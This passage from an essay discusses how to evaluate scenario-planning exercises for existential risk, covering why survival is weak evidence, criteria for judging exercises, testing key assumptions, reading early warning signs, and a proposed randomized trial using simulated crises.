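
We cannot settle whether scenario planning works for existential risk by looking at results, because even a century of survival would be almost no evidence either way. Suppose we think scenario planning is equally likely to have halved the risk of extinction this century, from 10% to 5%, or to have made no difference. Humanity's chance of reaching 2100 would be 95% in the first case and 90% in the second. Survival should therefore raise our confidence that scenario planning halved the risk only from 50% to about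 51% (0.95 ÷ 1.85).

### How to judge an exercise

Hulme and Dessai (2008), cited by the European Environment Agency, distinguish three ways in which scenarios can succeed. The future may turn out as the scenarios described, decisions based on them may prove robust, or people may learn from taking part. Predictive accuracy is a poor test for existential risk, because planners hope to prevent the futures they describe, and robustness may take a century to judge. Learning is easier to observe, but participants can learn a lot without acting on it.

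Organisers can instead check whether the exercise led to better work on the decision:

| Question | What to record beforehand | What to look for afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Did the plan change? | What each person would choose now, and why | A new choice, or new reasons for the old one, that someone can trace to a scenario |
| Did anyone test the assumptions? | What the plan relies on, and what would count against it | A completed test, and a response to its result |
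| Did people read the early signs correctly? | What each possible reading of a signpost would mean | Accurate short-range forecasts, and prompt action at the agreed triggers |

Scenario planning can change a plan without improving it, and a good exercise may confirm a plan that was already sound, so participants' reasons matter as much as their choices. Phadnis and colleagues recommend recording how people justify their choices, which can reveal an effect even when the choice stays the same. Independent judges could compare the reasons given before and after the exercise without knowing which were which. They should repeat the comparison a year later, because participants may return to old habits after the workshop.

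Planners will be tempted to test the assumptions that are easiest to test. The foundation could run a mock inspection within months, for example, but would find it much harder to test whether a hostile government would admit real inspectors. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the planners tested the assumption whose failure would do the most damage and, if they couldn't, whether they changed the plan to rely on it less.

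Planners come closest to testing a scenario against events when they read early signs correctly. They have to write down in advance what each sign would mean, or they can fit almost any news to the scenario they prefer. Even then, as with *AI 2027*, accurate near-term predictions do not prove that the later parts of a story are right. Planners can also run drills that give staff a series of simulated reports, only some of which contain a real warning. A team that acts on nine of ten real warnings but also on half of the false ones is not ready to control an emergency programme.

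Researchers could also repeat an invented catastrophe many times, much as Gong and colleagues used an invented fishery. They could randomly assign teams to a scenario exercise or to the same amount of forecasting work, then have each team manage a simulated crisis without being told its cause. If the scenario exercise raised the share of teams that avoided disaster from 50% to 70%, researchers would need about 93 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. RAND has already run hundreds of its AI exercises, so a trial of this size is feasible. The trial would test how teams handle a simulated crisis, so researchers would still have to argue that a real one would be similar.
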